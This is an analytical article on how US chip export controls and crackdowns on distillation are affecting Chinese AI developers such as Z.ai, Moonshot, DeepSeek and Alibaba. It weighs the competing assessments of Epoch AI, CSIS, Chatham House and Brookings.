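In 2025, DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei chips. Its researchers had found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, according to McGuire. A developer could make up for slower chips by using more of them, if it could get them, but not for software that crashes halfway through a run. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and to accept the extra cost of Chinese ones only when they have to.

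Alibaba is more optimistic. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November 2026 that the company's own chips could already train "ultra-large-scale" models. But he expected production to ramp up only in 2027 or 2028, so Alibaba's problem for now may be the number of chips rather than their quality.

### The delays of November 2026

In late November, Reuters reported that two leading Chinese laboratories, Z.ai and Moonshot, were running into delays. It cited anonymous sources, and neither company commented.

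Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, quotes one source as saying that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. Z.ai still hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but a new rule on renting chips abroad could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

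The delay that has already happened has to do with distillation, and the chip rule could cause another. The latest chip restrictions are unlikely to be the main reason for the delay to Z.ai's model, although Vale (2026) blames them in *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*. A model due for release in November would have needed most of its training before the rule took effect, and the grace period for existing data centers runs into February.

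Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it rents its training chips abroad. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites reporting by The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to developing Kimi K3. If Moonshot lost all of them, the people who spoke to Reuters expect the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4's release around mid-2027.

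Less frequent releases would lengthen the average lag even if Moonshot's models were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose each model comes out four months behind the frontier. With a release every six months, the lag grows to ten months before the next model arrives and averages seven. With a release every year, it grows to 16 months and averages ten.

Both companies are looking for ways around the problem. The Next Web's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) says that Moonshot switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy, and that the company is trying to rent more chips in Europe. Renting there may not help much, because the rule covers data centers anywhere outside the United States. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data center, which runs on Chinese chips. On November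 23 it also released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with a new design that it says performs like one three or four times the size.

The best evidence about the chip rule comes from executives who spoke under their own names. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors that the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". His colleague James Mitchell saw no effect on Tencent's cloud business, which mainly runs finished models and needs only a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips to do so. Wu said it was "too early" to know what would happen to Alibaba's Qwen models. These are forecasts, and nobody can compare them with actual releases until well into 2027.

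### What policy analysts conclude

McGuire regards Huawei's weakness as evidence that the controls work. He calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would still produce less than half of Nvidia's computing power. His figures are persuasive evidence about chips but much weaker evidence about models, since the shortage he describes lasted through 2025 and most of 2026 without clearly lengthening China's lag.

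He would presumably answer that the effect takes time. That is sensible but hard to disprove, because a short lag can always be put down to not enough time having passed. The gap did widen in November 2026, but American releases caused that, and they came before the new rental rule could have slowed anyone down.

In *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, Miller (2025), a historian of the chip industry, proposed a broader test of the controls, based on China's chipmaking, the sophistication of its models, and its share of the AI infrastructure market. The controls look much better judged by chipmaking and infrastructure than by the quality of Chinese models. Huawei is years behind Nvidia, and American cloud companies dominate the global business of building AI data centers.

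The London think tank Chatham House expects the controls to fail. Its *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling is too profitable to stop, that better algorithms increasingly replace raw computing power, and that countries gain more from using AI widely than from having the best model. The smuggling claim is well supported. The claim about algorithms is weaker, because better algorithms also help American laboratories, and its main example, DeepSeek, trained V3 on Nvidia chips. Chatham House also recommends thresholds on computing power and checks on cloud users, and Washington introduced similar measures seven months later.

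CSIS argues that the controls have backfired by helping China's chip industry. Beijing had spent an estimated $150 billion on the industry since 2014, but it met only about 30 percent of the country's chip demand in 2025, against a target of 70 percent. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese companies' share of China's AI chip market to reach 50 percent in 2026. But Washington and Beijing have both been pushing Nvidia out of that market, so the Chinese share would rise even if Chinese factories made no more chips. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei can't get foreign memory, its output could fall from just under 4 percent of Nvidia's worldwide output in 2026 to about 1 percent in 2028.

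CSIS concedes that the controls slowed China's use of large AI models in the short run, so its argument is compatible with the controls causing part of today's lag. The disagreement is about their effect in the 2030s. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has an obvious interest in the outcome because he wants to keep selling to China, but some of his would-be customers also predict that the controls will help Chinese chipmakers. Lau told investors that the controls would "speed up" the Chinese chip industry and that every Chinese company would end up relying on it.

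The Brookings Institution's *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) discusses an argument by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman that the right policy depends on how close we are to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work. If it is near and hard to imitate, a delay of a few months could give the United States a permanent advantage. If progress is leveling off, the same delay would gain very little, and Nvidia would lose its largest foreign market.

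Brookings recommended looser controls in February 2026 because scaling seemed to have "hit a wall". Since then, OpenAI's progress in pretraining has sped up sharply, and the frontier has kept rising on Epoch's index. By Brookings' reasoning, which holds up better than its recommendation, each month of delay is now more valuable than it looked in February, even if the controls caused only two or three months of the lag.
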